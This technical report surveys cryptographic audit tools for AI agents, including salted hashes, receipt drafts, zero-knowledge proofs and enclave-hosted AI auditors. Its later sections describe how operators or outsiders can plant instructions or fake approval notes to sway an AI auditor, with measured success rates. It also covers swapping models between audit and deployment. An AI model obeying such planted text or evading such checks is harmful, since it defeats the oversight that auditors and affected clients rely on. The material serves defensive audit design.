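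The tags match only if both logs contain exactly the same values. Two systems often record times a few seconds apart, so including a time in the hash can prevent a match. Farley's draft has this problem in an optional matching field, which hashes the agent's identifier, the type of action, the permissions required and a timestamp. Because the hash uses no key or salt, someone who knows the other values can find the time of an action by trying all 86.4 million milliseconds in a day. The field also leaves out the action's arguments, so a match does not show that the two systems recorded the same recipient.

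The auditor has to keep the tags confidential, because the firm and the portal both know the key and could test guesses against each other's lists. Private set intersection avoids a shared key. It lets two parties find the entries they have in common without revealing the rest. In one common version, the firm has a secret number a and the portal has a secret number b:

1. The firm converts each entry x into a number H(x) and sends H(x)ᵃ. The arithmetic takes place in a system where nobody can feasibly work back to a.
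2. The portal raises each value to the power b and returns H(x)ᵃᵇ. It also sends H(y)ᵇ for each of its own entries, in random order.
3. The firm raises the portal's values to the power a, which gives H(y)ᵃᵇ.
4. Equal results mean equal entries, because the order of the powers makes no difference.

The firm learns which of its entries the portal also has, and how many the portal has in total. But the firm could add invented entries to find out whether the portal had dealt with a particular client. Both sides should therefore seal their lists beforehand, so that the auditor can check some entries against the original logs. This version also relies on mathematics that a large quantum computer could break. If a neutral auditor is available, keyed hashes are probably good enough and much easier to explain. Neither method can detect an upload that both companies agree to leave out.

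### Drafts for agent receipts and audit trails

Several authors submitted draft formats for agent records to the IETF in 2026. Anyone may submit a draft, and each version expires after six months. Sharif's first version was listed as an individual draft with no publication route assigned. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) is also an individual submission, and Farley labels the receipt format independent and informational. None of the three is an internet standard.

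| Draft | Who signs | What the hashes cover | What stays hidden | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farley | The system that checks the policy | The policy files, the previous receipt and, optionally, salted fields | Prompts and tool arguments | Third revision, expires 2 March 2027 |
| Sharif | The agent or, preferably, a separate recorder; signing is optional | The whole previous record, and unsalted inputs, outputs and parameters | Raw inputs and outputs | First revision, expires 19 February 2027 |
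| Stone | The holder of a key supplied with the log; signing is optional | Seven fields of each entry, without inputs or outputs | Inputs with labels such as "password" or "token" | March version expired in September |

Stone's format has a serious flaw because its hash covers only the entry number, session, type of action, tool, cost, time and previous hash. Someone could change the recipient of tx-23 from press@example.net to a client's address, and both the chain and the signature would still verify. The draft nevertheless states that a change to any field is detectable. Each archive also comes with its own checking program and public key, so a dishonest operator could supply a program that approves everything. An auditor should use separate software and get the key from another source. Farley considers a signature checked with a key from the receipt itself worse than no signature, because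 it gives false assurance.

Farley's draft is the best suited of the three to partial disclosure because only it has salted fields. It hashes each policy file separately, so an outsider with the published files can confirm which version applied. But an "allow" receipt, like a grant, records only permission, so the operator needs a second receipt for the action. The draft defers a full format for disclosures, including who may receive them and when they expire, to a later revision. Of the eleven implementations it lists, eight come from Farley's own projects. The other three, from Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Sigstore, read receipts, evaluate policies or provide timestamps, but do not sign receipts.

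In the draft AGTP-LOG (Hood, 2026), the platform that runs the log signs the entries, so the agent cannot forge them. This protects against a faulty agent but gives an outside auditor little extra protection if the operator also runs the platform. This version of the draft expired on 27 November.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz renewed their proposal for linked records in September, and the new version expires on 11 March 2027. It leaves auditors to decide whether they need a transparency log, evidence of which software produced a record, both or neither. It also lets agents send their records to each other's stores over the connection they already use, so a client's agent could keep a copy that the firm cannot alter. Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that this requires more trust than an independent store, because whoever runs each agent also runs its store.

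An operator choosing a format now could use Farley's salted fields and Sharif's separate recorder, but should expect the details to change. Sello, in which the receiving service signs, still gives better evidence of an action than any format that only the operator's systems sign.

### How long a seal lasts

Signatures will probably need replacing before hashes do. A sufficiently large quantum computer could forge the elliptic-curve signatures that Farley, Sharif and Stone all use. A forger could then create a false grant, date it March 2026 and give it a valid signature. Farley notes that finding data to match a given SHA-256 hash would take about 2¹²⁸ steps even with a quantum computer, which is infeasible.

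Some current cryptography is now a concern even without quantum computers. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 5 December 2026, reports that while testing unreleased models, the two companies separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

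The statement does not name any algorithms, so an auditor cannot use it to decide whether a particular seal has become weaker. According to the statement, the weaknesses "have always existed", so a seal that uses an affected algorithm is not safe just because it is old, and an auditor cannot assume that nobody found the weakness earlier.

On 3 December, NIST (2026) responded to the recent research by urging organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026) had already completed its timetable in October, in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms after 2030, and EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports that it will disallow quantum-vulnerable public-key algorithms altogether after 2035.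 If the firm has to keep its March 2026 records for ten years, it will still hold them, with their original signatures, after the 2035 deadline.

Newer signature schemes can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no production system was affected. An operator should therefore choose a standardised scheme and expect to replace it eventually. Farley's format allows the change because each receipt specifies its signature algorithm and one chain can contain several.

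Replacing the algorithm for new records leaves the old ones under their original signatures. The firm can re-seal them:

1. It checks the old hashes, signatures and outside checkpoints while they are still trustworthy.
2. It gathers each record together with its old signatures, timestamps and public keys.
3. It hashes these bundles with a current hash function and builds a new Merkle tree.
4. It signs the root with a post-quantum algorithm such as ML-DSA, which NIST has standardised.
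5. It obtains a timestamp for the root from an outside party that also uses a post-quantum algorithm.

One new signature can cover a million records, so most of the work is reading and hashing them. The Evidence Record Syntax, a 2007 IETF standard, lets the archive skip that work when only the signatures are ageing, by putting a new timestamp on the old one. If the hash function is weakening, the archive has to hash the original data again. The firm cannot do this for fields it has erased, and neither can the operator of an outside log that holds only hashes.

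Re-sealing shows that the records existed in their present form on the day of the new timestamp. If the firm re-seals its records in 2027, a grant forged in 2031 will be missing from the 2027 tree. A grant forged before the re-sealing would be included, so the firm should re-seal before an attack becomes public. An auditor who received the root in March 2026 and kept it safe can check the records against that copy even if every signature scheme of the time has failed, because the comparison depends only on the hash function.

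Sello publishes encrypted receipts, so anyone can copy them today and read them if the encryption later fails. Adding new seals would not make those copies secret again. For records that must stay private for decades, a salted hash is safer to publish because it contains no encrypted message to recover.

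## Zero-knowledge proofs about hidden records

Salted fields let the firm reveal part of a record and keep the rest hidden. This doesn't help when the firm has to protect the field being checked. To show that a refund was within a $25 limit, for example, the firm would have to reveal the amount. A zero-knowledge proof lets it prove that the amount was within the limit without revealing anything else about it.

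One party, the prover, constructs the proof from the hidden data, and another, the verifier, checks it. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, gives the three standard guarantees:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and the prover is honest, the verifier accepts the proof, except with negligible probability.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept it, except with negligible probability.
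- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns only that the statement is true. Formally, someone without the hidden data could produce a perfect imitation of everything the verifier sees.

Completeness here is a property of the proof system, not of the log. A proof system can have all three guarantees even if the log it draws on is missing half of the agent's actions.

In the original form of these proofs, the verifier sent the prover random challenges. Most practical systems now use the Fiat–Shamir method, which replaces each challenge with a hash of everything the prover has fixed so far. The prover can then produce a single file that an auditor can check months later. The method is easy to get wrong because the hash has to cover the whole statement being proved. Bünz, Bootle and colleagues (2017) introduced one of the most widely used proof systems in *Bulletproofs* and later had to correct a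 mistake in their description of this step. An operator should therefore use an established software library rather than write its own.

### Proving that a payment is within a limit

Suppose an agent issues a refund of $18 and the firm wants to prove that the refund was no more than $25. In cents, the hidden amount v is 1,800 and the limit is 2,500.

1. The firm picks a random number r and publishes the commitment C = vG + rH. G and H are fixed public points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add such points or multiply them by whole numbers, but nobody can feasibly work back from the result to the multiplier.
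2. The auditor computes 2,500G − C, which equals (2,500 − v)G − rH. This is a commitment to the gap between the limit and the refund. The gap is 700 cents, but the auditor does not learn that.
3. The firm proves that v and 2,500 − v both lie between 0 and 2³² − 1. A proof of this kind is called a range proof.
4. If the range proofs pass, v is at least 0 and at most 2,500, so the refund was within the limit.

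The range proofs are necessary because the arithmetic wraps round, as on a clock. A $40 refund would make the gap −1,500, which the arithmetic turns into a number more than 70 digits long, far outside the permitted range. *A Survey on Zero Knowledge Range Proofs and Applications* (2019) explains that the range must be much smaller than the point at which the numbers wrap. The proof about v itself stops the firm from committing to a negative refund, which would also leave a positive gap.

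One way to build a range proof is to write the hidden number in binary. The gap of 700 is 1010111100, or 512 + 128 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 4. The firm commits to each binary digit separately and proves that each commitment contains either 0 or 1, without revealing which. The auditor multiplies each commitment by its place value, adds up the results and checks that the total equals the commitment to the gap. If the firm uses 32 digits, this proves that the gap is between 0 and 2³² − 1.

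In Gopalakrishna's tests, this simple method produced a 28.3-kilobyte proof for a 32-digit number in about three-quarters of a second. Bulletproofs compress the same proof to 608 bytes. According to Stanford University's *Bulletproofs*, they also need no trusted setup, though they take longer to check than SNARKs, another family of proofs. Many SNARKs need a trusted setup, in which someone generates public parameters from secret random values. Anyone who kept those values could forge proofs, so an auditor who accepts such a proof also has to trust whoever ran the setup.

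The commitment C hides the amount even from someone with unlimited computing power, because for every possible amount there is some r that gives the same C. A large quantum computer could find those values of r, so it could forge proofs but not uncover old amounts. This protects confidentiality better than publishing encrypted receipts. Researchers are developing range proofs that should resist quantum forgery, such as the one in *A Practical Post-Quantum Distributed Ledger Protocol for Financial Institutions* (2026).

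### A gateway that checks proofs

Gopalakrishna built a working system that uses these proofs between agents. In the main example, a trading agent prepares an order for a retail client, and a risk agent has to confirm that the order is within the client's limit of $10 million. Normally, the trading agent would send the order's value or simply state that it complies. Sending the value reveals more than the risk agent needs, and a statement from a manipulated agent may be false. The proof gateway replaces both with these steps:

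1. The risk agent asks for a proof that the order complies with a named rule.
2. The gateway issues a request record. It contains a one-time number, the rule and its version, the order's identifier, the identities of both agents and the time.
3. Software located beside the client's data fetches the order's value, commits to it and constructs the proof.
4. The gateway checks the proof against the limit in the rule.
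5. It adds an entry to a hash-chained log and tells the risk agent that the order may proceed.

The order was worth $7.35 million, but that figure does not appear in the messages between the agents or in the log. The gateway contains no language model, so instructions hidden in a document cannot influence its decision.

A governance team defines and signs each rule, and the gateway checks the signature whenever it uses the rule. If agents could define rules, a compromised agent could register a limit so high that every order would pass. Central control also protects privacy, because someone who could choose any limit could work out the exact amount of a refund by asking whether it was below $12.50, then below $6.25 or $18.75, and so on. With 2,500 possible amounts, 12 questions would be enough.

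The prover ties a proof to one action by including the whole request record in the hash that replaces the verifier's challenge. A proof for one order then fails if anyone presents it for another order, under a different version of the rule or with another one-time number. Gopalakrishna ran eleven experiments, and the system behaved as intended in all eleven. Most were attacks, such as replaying proofs, altering them and registering unsigned rules. In one, a dishonest prover put a 2 where a binary digit should be and tried 2,000 times to forge the proof that it was 0 or 1. Every attempt failed, although this tests the software and not the underlying mathematics.

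On one virtual processor, a 32-bit range proof took 6.2 milliseconds to construct and 1.0 millisecond to check, and was 608 bytes long. Showing that a payment is within a limit requires two such proofs. Judging by the paper's size formula and its results for longer numbers, a combined proof should take about 12 milliseconds to construct and be about 672 bytes long. That is fast enough for an agent to prove every payment as it makes it.

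The trading system has to refuse any order without a proof, because an agent could otherwise bypass the gateway by placing orders another way. The gateway and anyone watching the network can still see which rule an agent invoked and when, and a burst of limit checks would reveal that the client was trading. Each log entry holds only a hash of the proof, so somebody has to keep the proof itself if an auditor is to check it again later.

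### When the committed value is not the true one

A range proof shows that the committed number falls within a range, but that number may differ from the one in the real transaction. If the firm's software commits to $18 while the payment system sends $40, the proof is still valid but leads to a wrong conclusion about the payment. Gopalakrishna calls this problem source integrity and considers it a greater obstacle than the resources needed to construct proofs.

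The simplest remedy is for the system that holds the true value to sign the commitment. For a refund, this could be the payment system, with the proving software running beside it so that the agent never handles the amount. Alternatively, the payment system can give the agent the amount with a signature that ties it to the commitment, so that the agent sees the amount but cannot change it undetected. Both arrangements require the auditor to trust the payment system, so they help most when an outside company runs it.

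Gopalakrishna also proposes running the proving software in an enclave, a hardware-isolated area of a computer. The enclave can issue an attestation, which is a signed statement identifying the program it is running. The attestation also includes a hash of the commitment, the rule, the action and the one-time number. The proof depends on a hash of the attestation, so nobody can combine a genuine attestation with a proof from a different program. The governance team signs the fingerprint of the approved proving program to prevent an agent from substituting its own.

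Gopalakrishna tested this design with a mock attestation authority, a software stand-in for the hardware. Anyone could derive the mock authority's secret key, so the test showed that the parts work together but not that they are secure. Even with real hardware, the attestation would identify the program but not establish that it had received the true amount. To prevent the computer's owner from supplying a false amount, the program also needs an encrypted connection to the payment system that ends inside the enclave. Gopalakrishna specifies this connection but has not yet built it.

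### An approved request and an executed one

Proofs can also cover a whole permission check. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) describes a proof that a particular agent's request satisfies a particular policy. The verifier sees the agent's identifier, the policy version, a one-time number, the time, and hashes of the request and its context, but not the request itself or the facts that entitle the agent to make it. The firm could use such a proof to show that tx-19 met policy P-7 without naming the recipient.

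Their prototype took 352 milliseconds to construct an 805-byte proof and 309 milliseconds to check it. These times include starting the software, so they are not comparable with Gopalakrishna's. The prototype leaves out the context and the policy version.

A valid proof of this kind does not show that the agent carried out the request described in the proof. The agent could prove that an email to a client is permitted and then send a different email to press@example.net. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández argue that no proof made before the action can close this gap, because the proof has no access to what happens afterwards. The firm could narrow the gap by having the mail gateway hash each email it delivers the same way the request was hashed, so that an auditor can compare the two hashes.

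The rule inside the proof may also differ from the written policy. If a programmer encoded P-7 to check only the first attachment, an email with a second, unapproved attachment would still produce a valid proof. An auditor therefore has to examine the encoded rule as well as the policy document.

The design also hashes the request without a salt, so an auditor could confirm a guess at its details. The zero-knowledge guarantee does not prevent this, because the hash is part of the public statement.

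### Auditing a machine-learning system

An audit may also have to establish which model produced a result. If the firm uses a second AI system to review emails, for example, an auditor may want evidence that the approved version did the reviewing. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, present a framework called ZKMLOps for questions like this. It covers four stages in the life of a machine-learning system:

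- data and preprocessing, such as how the developer collected, cleaned and labelled the data
- training and offline metrics, such as accuracy or fairness before release
- inference, meaning whether the model computed a given output correctly
- online metrics, such as whether accuracy has drifted since release

The operator's staff first choose the stage, the model and a suitable proof system. They record their reasons, and any weaknesses they have accepted, in a short document. The software then runs setup, key exchange, proof generation and verification for each audit.

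In the paper's example, a financial institution has to show that its approved model produced a credit score, but the model is a trade secret. The institution publishes a hash of the model and a Merkle root of the inputs that the regulator has approved. It then proves that the model with that hash, applied to an input in that set, gave the stated score. The auditor receives the proof, a key for checking it, the hash and the root, but not the model or the applicant's data.

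Proofs for small models took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds to generate and 0.15 to 0.33 seconds to check. The surrounding software added about half a second per audit. Proofs for image-recognition models with 0.4 to 3.5 million parameters all took about 7.8 seconds, because the proving software padded every calculation to the same size. Scaramuzza and colleagues ran each image-recognition model only once, and proofs for much larger models may take longer.

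Language models are far larger. Gopalakrishna cites a proving time of about 15 minutes for one inference by a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving 20 model calls in an agent's task would take about five hours. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the time and memory required depend heavily on the model's design and the length of the text.

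Scaramuzza and colleagues compare full proofs with methods that need fewer computing resources. They measured the resources used by full proofs and sampling on small models, but took the figures for the other methods from earlier studies of different models and hardware, so the comparison is rough.

| Method | Cost | What the auditor has to trust | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof of every result | About 100,000 times the cost of running the model | The cryptography | Individual results that someone may check much later |
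| Proofs of a random 1 per cent | About 1,000 times, averaged over all results | The cryptography and the sampling | Continuous streams of results |
| Secure hardware | 1.05 to 2.13 times | The chip's maker and the chip's resistance to attack | High volumes |
| Several parties computing jointly on hidden data | 30 seconds and gigabytes of traffic for one result in one study | That the parties do not collude | Poorly suited to checking results later |

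They recommend full proofs for audits on demand, where an auditor asks about one decision and wants evidence that can still be checked later. This seems right, since half a second of computing is trivial for a single disputed loan. Sampling is good at detecting a model that is wrong most of the time, but a 1 per cent sample has only a 1 in 100 chance of including one particular false result.

The proof covers the model whose hash the institution published, which may not be the model it uses for customers. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment-integrity gap and mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars behaved differently during tests. An institution could likewise use the approved model to generate proofs for the auditor while using another for its customers. Closing the gap requires evidence from the running service, such as an attestation or a log of every input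 and output linked to the model's hash.

The proof covers a rounded version of the model, because these proof systems work with whole numbers. Rounding can introduce relative errors of up to one part in a thousand, enough to change the outcome for an applicant right at the threshold. The evaluation tested only inference, so the framework's use for training data or fairness is still a proposal.

Neither of the proof systems they tested resists quantum computers. They accept this for the credit example because they expect the proof to matter for only five to ten years. That now looks optimistic, since a proof made in 2026 and needed for ten years would still be in use after NIST's 2035 deadline for phasing out this type of cryptography. The auditor could reduce the risk by checking the proof on receipt and getting a quantum-resistant timestamp for it. The operator could also repeat the proof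 with a system based only on hashes.

### Checks that depend on someone's judgement

All the statements so far are calculations, but many audit questions depend on a person's opinion or a physical test. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, ask whether such checks can also be zero-knowledge. In one example, an AI system assesses from medical records whether an employee is fit to work at heights. A physician has to judge the records, but the employer should not see them. In another, a company wants to convince a partner that a secret molecule passes certain laboratory tests.

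They model the physician or laboratory as an oracle, which means a source of answers that anyone can question but nobody can predict. Their main result is that no method can keep the data secret for every check that relies on an oracle, even if the verifier may spend as much time as the full check would take. The argument runs as follows for the molecule:

1. Imagine a table with a row for every possible molecule and a column for every test, filled with random results. Suppose that no molecule passes all the tests, which happens in about 37 per cent of such tables.
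2. A dishonest company picks a molecule at random. It runs the honest proving procedure but feeds it false results in which that molecule passed everything.
3. The partner receives exactly the messages that an honest company would send if the molecule really had passed.
4. The partner can tell the two cases apart only by testing that molecule, and to do so it has to know what the molecule is. Any check that reliably catches the dishonest company therefore reveals an honest company's secret.

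The result also covers debate, a proposed method of oversight in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. If both systems have the secret data, a dishonest one can reveal it. If only one has it, the judge and the opponent together are in the position of the partner above, so the same argument applies.

The proof uses random answers, but real laboratory results have patterns. It also rules out only a method that works for every check. Private checks may still exist for particular questions, but an operator would have to find and justify each one separately.

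Chiesa and colleagues then show that secrecy becomes possible if the oracle signs every answer together with the question. The physician signs each judgement about the records. The prover proves that it holds records and validly signed answers that together support the conclusion "fit to work at heights". The employer can check this proof by ordinary calculation, without questioning the physician or seeing the records. The only cryptographic assumption is a hash function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. The paper establishes that such a system can exist but includes no measurements of one.

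The signer still sees the confidential questions, and everyone has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and protect the signing key. Because a careless physician's signature is as valid as a careful one's, the proof shows that the physician reached a certain judgement, but not that the judgement was sound.

### Audit questions that suit these proofs

| Audit question | What the operator can prove | What the auditor needs besides the proof |
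|---|---|---|
| Was the refund within its limit? | The hidden amount lies between zero and the limit | Evidence that the hidden amount is the one paid |
| Was the recipient on the approved list? | The hidden address is one of the entries under the list's Merkle root | The root as it stood when the agent acted |
| Did the month's refunds stay within the total? | The hidden amounts add up to no more than the total | Evidence that no refund is missing |
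| Did a qualified person sign the review? | The hidden review has a valid signature from a key on the list of reviewers | Evidence of who controlled the key |
| Was the review sensible? | Nothing that settles the question | Someone competent who can read the review and the material |

Totals are easy to prove because commitments can be added. If C₁ and C₂ hide two refunds, C₁ + C₂ hides their sum, and the firm can prove that the sum is within the limit as it would for a single payment. Each refund also needs its own range proof, because otherwise a hidden refund of −$1,000 could conceal $1,000 of overspending. In Gopalakrishna's tests, combining the proofs for 16 amounts into one reduced their total size from 10,752 bytes to 928. *A Survey on Zero Knowledge Range Proofs and Applications* describes Provisions, a similar method that lets a Bitcoin exchange prove it holds enough funds to cover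 its customers' balances.

These proofs also suit message counts. *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (Jing and Qi, 2025) describes a system for checking bills and compliance without showing an auditor the messages between agents. The agents exchange messages as usual and construct the proofs afterwards. According to Gopalakrishna, an outside auditor can then verify the messages' format, the number of each type and how much text the models processed. This is closer to an ordinary audit than the proof gateway is, because the agents can see each other's data and only the auditor cannot.

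An operator cannot use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a review was sensible, because nobody can reduce that judgement to a calculation. Gopalakrishna gives the similar example of whether a message is appropriate for a client. The operator can prove that a model or a person gave a particular answer about specific hidden material, but an auditor who doubts the answer has to read the material or appoint someone who is allowed to.

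A zero-knowledge proof is often unnecessary, even where it would work. If the auditor may see the fields needed for P-7 in confidence, the firm can open them instead, which is easier to explain and leaves less to go wrong. A proof is worth the extra effort when the deciding value has to stay secret from the verifier, as with a client's order, a competitor's prices or a proprietary model.

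## AI auditors running in secure hardware

When an audit question calls for judgement but no outside person may read the records, an AI system could read them and pass on only its conclusion. The operator needs assurance that the AI auditor will not leak the records, and the outside party needs assurance that the operator has not tampered with the auditor. Running the AI auditor in an enclave can give each of them some of that assurance.

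### What an enclave proves

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how enclaves work. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The computer's owner can switch the enclave off but, if the hardware works as designed, cannot read its contents.

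An outside party checks the enclave through attestation:

1. As the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software it loads. This hash is called the measurement.
2. The outside party sends a one-time number. The program in the enclave requests an attestation that includes this number and the hash of a newly created public key.
3. The chip signs a statement containing the measurement, the number, the key's hash, and its own firmware version and settings.
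4. The outside party checks the signature and the number, and compares the measurement with the one it expected. It should also reject outdated firmware and any enclave that has debugging switched on.
5. It then encrypts its messages so that only the holder of the new key can read them.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a guide to one manufacturer's enclaves, notes that the measurement covers the software loaded at launch but not anything the enclave later reads from a disk or downloads. If an AI auditor loads its model or instructions after launch, the outside party needs a further check on them.

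Attestation identifies the program but does not make its conclusions correct. A chip will sign the measurement of any program, including one with a hidden back door. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) points out that if the program is secret, an outsider learns only that something with a certain hash is running. The AI auditor's code should therefore be public, and anyone should be able to rebuild it and get the same measurement. Even then, the auditor may misread a record, and the attestation will still be valid.

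### How Agentic Witnessing works

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, April 2026) proposes a protocol in which an AI auditor running in an enclave reads a data owner's files and answers a verifier's questions about them.

1. The data owner signs a ticket that limits the number of questions, for example to 40, and the number of times the auditor may consult the files for each question, for example to 50.
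2. The auditor starts in the enclave and creates its own signing key. The chip's attestation ties this key and the ticket to the auditor's measurement.
3. The data owner hashes every file and signs a hash of the whole list, which commits it to those files for the rest of the audit.
4. The verifier, itself an AI agent in Rowstron's design, breaks a broad question into simple ones and sends them to the auditor one at a time.
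5. The auditor lists, searches and reads files using tools that the data owner provides. It compares each file's hash with the list and stops the audit if they differ.
6. The auditor answers "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A fixed filter blocks any other output, so a verifier cannot trick the auditor into quoting a file.

The auditor and the data owner each keep a transcript of their exchanges as a hash chain. The chain starts from the file-list hash and the ticket, and each entry adds a request and its result. Both sign the latest hash each time they communicate, so neither can later deny what the auditor read. For each question, the data owner also signs the answer and the latest hash together, and the auditor then signs a short certificate for the verifier. The data owner could refuse to sign after seeing an unfavourable answer, so the verifier should treat a missing certificate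 as missing evidence.

At the end, the auditor writes a private report containing the questions, the full transcript and the reasons for each answer. Both sides receive a copy, but only the data owner can decrypt it. The owner could use the report in court to show what the auditor had read and why it reached its conclusion. The encryption protects the owner's secrets, but a verifier who doubts an answer cannot examine the reasoning without the owner's cooperation or a legal order. A verifier should therefore require the owner by contract to keep the report and its key.

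### Why 40 answers reveal at most 80 bits

Each question has four possible answers, so one answer carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. Forty questions have 4⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁰ possible sequences of answers, so the verifier learns at most 80 bits. This limit holds even if the verifier chooses each question based on earlier answers, because the number of possible sequences stays the same.

This is far too little to copy a set of documents or recover a random 256-bit key. Even with the best-chosen questions, the verifier would have at most a 1 in 2¹⁷⁶ chance of guessing the key.

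However, the bound measures only the amount of information that leaves the enclave, not its sensitivity, and 80 bits can reveal a great deal about a person or a business. A single "true" could confirm that the firm is advising a client on a takeover. Ten true-or-false answers can identify one employee among 1,000, because each answer halves the list and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Thirty can recover any nine-digit number, such as a US Social Security number.

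Rowstron suggests letting the data owner approve each question before the auditor answers it, which would help protect sensitive facts. The owner also has to count questions across sessions, since two sessions of 40 questions each can reveal up to 160 bits. The time taken to answer can also leak information. Rowstron suggests giving every answer the same delay, such as 20 minutes, but has not implemented this. With a 20-minute delay, 40 questions would take more than 13 hours.

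### Results on 21 research codebases

Rowstron tested the method on 21 computer-science papers with public code, treating the code as private. The test computer's processor lacked the necessary hardware, so Rowstron simulated the enclave and its attestation. The auditor used Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a Google model that ran outside the simulated enclave.

The verifier assessed five properties of each codebase. As a negative control, Rowstron then repeated the audits with a randomly chosen wrong paper.

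| Property | Result with the right paper | Result with a wrong paper |
|---|---|---|
| The code implements the system in the paper | 18 yes, 2 partial, 1 no | All 21 no |
| There is good evidence that the paper's results came from the code | 19 yes, 2 no | All 21 no |
| The code seems complete and tested | 17 yes, 4 no | 6 answers changed |
| The code is of production or prototype quality | 5 production, 16 prototype | 4 answers changed |
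| The cryptography is correct | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 8 answers changed |

All 42 answers on the negative controls for the first two properties were correct, but this was an easy test because a random paper usually describes a completely different system. Rowstron's audit of the project's own code gives a harder example. The auditor found that the code did not yet contain the limits on the number of questions described in a draft of the paper.

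The last three properties concern only the code, so changing the paper should not have changed the answers about them. Yet 18 of those 63 answers (29 per cent) changed. Rowstron gives the share as below 20 per cent, which is true only of all 105 answers. Rowstron regards the changed answers as borderline cases, but an operator could still pass or fail an audit by chance.

Rowstron inspected the five unexpected answers on the first two properties and judged them correct. One was "no" to a question about evidence for the paper's results. That was correct for the files supplied, but it could mislead someone about the paper, which pointed to a different version of the code for reproducing its results.

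The study gives no overall accuracy rate because Rowstron did not check every statement by hand. A coding tool with full access to the code and papers reviewed the auditor's verdicts. It agreed with all the answers on the first two properties and raised 11 objections on the others, eight to the answer itself and three only to the supporting evidence. The tool used the same Gemini model as the auditor and could see its verdicts, so it may have repeated some of the auditor's errors.

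Some of the apparent errors were basic. The auditor reported that one project had no documentation or list of required software, but the tool found both. The auditor also called another project complete, although the tool found that its source files were empty skeletons. An auditor that overlooked an existing record in an agent's log could report a compliant email as a violation.

### A local model or a remote one

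An AI auditor can run a small model inside the enclave or send what it reads to a more capable model elsewhere. Rowstron describes both options but tested only the remote one. A possible third option is to run a proprietary model inside the enclave. Trask and colleagues did this in November 2026 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, using an enclave with an Nvidia H100 chip, but they tested the model on confidential questions and did not use it as an auditor.

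| | Small local model | Remote frontier model | Proprietary model in an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the records | Nobody outside the enclave | The model's provider sees whatever the auditor sends | Nobody outside the enclave, if its software is sound |
| What the attestation can cover | The auditor and the model | The auditor only | The auditor and the model, though some code may be secret |
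| Evidence from these studies | None on audit quality | The 21 codebases | The set-up works, but nobody tested it for audits |

When the auditor uses a remote model, the data owner supplies the account, so the owner's existing confidentiality agreement with the model provider can apply. Relying on the provider brings back part of the trust that the enclave was meant to remove. The verifier also has to trust the provider about which model answered, because the attestation covers only the auditor's own program.

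Running a proprietary model in an enclave avoids sending records to its provider, but for now it still requires trusting that provider. In Trask and colleagues' test, nobody outside Google could inspect all the model's code. Google also ran the cloud service and helped to sign and verify the attestation. The outside evaluator knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. The largest models would need many connected chips, which the researchers plan to try next.

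### Text that tries to sway the auditor

An operator could plant text in its files telling the auditor to ignore errors and answer "true". Rowstron acknowledges that the protocol can't prevent this, because the auditor has to read the files. The protocol relies on deterrence instead, since the operator must plant the text before the audit begins and the signed transcript preserves it as evidence. But the transcript is in the private report, so the verifier may never see it. The verifier can ask whether any file contains text meant to influence the auditor, but the answer comes from the same model, which the text may already have influenced.

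Small models may be especially vulnerable to planted instructions. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on legal cases. A planted instruction changed between 18.5 and 41.4 per cent of their verdicts, depending on the model. Models of this size are the easiest to run in an enclave, so using an enclave for privacy may make the auditor easier to manipulate.

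More capable models are better at resisting crude instructions. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found that language models acting as judges mostly ignored planted claims about grading, as instructed, but fake citations changed about 30 per cent of each model's verdicts. In an agent's log, the equivalent of a fake citation would be a false note that an email was "approved under grant g-5531".

Agent logs contain emails and web pages written by outsiders, who could plant the text without the operator's knowledge. Its presence in the transcript would therefore not prove that the operator had cheated.

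### What to test before using agent logs

Rowstron expects the method to work on any kind of data, but the evaluation covered only code. Before relying on it for agent logs, an operator and a verifier would need to test at least the following:

- **Known violations.** Testers could hide a few emails without grants among thousands of compliant ones, then count both missed violations and false alarms.
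- **Missing evidence.** For tx-31, where the firm lost the grant log, the auditor should answer "unsure" and not report a violation.
- **Consistency.** The auditor should give the same answer when it receives the same question and files several times.
- **Search.** The data owner runs the search tool and could leave out an incriminating record. The auditor can detect this only if it later requests that record by another route. With 50 consultations per question, it also could not open 4,096 records one by one.
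- **Planted text.** The tests should include false references to approvals as well as direct instructions.
- **Real hardware.** The whole system should run in a genuine enclave, with attestations that the verifier checks.

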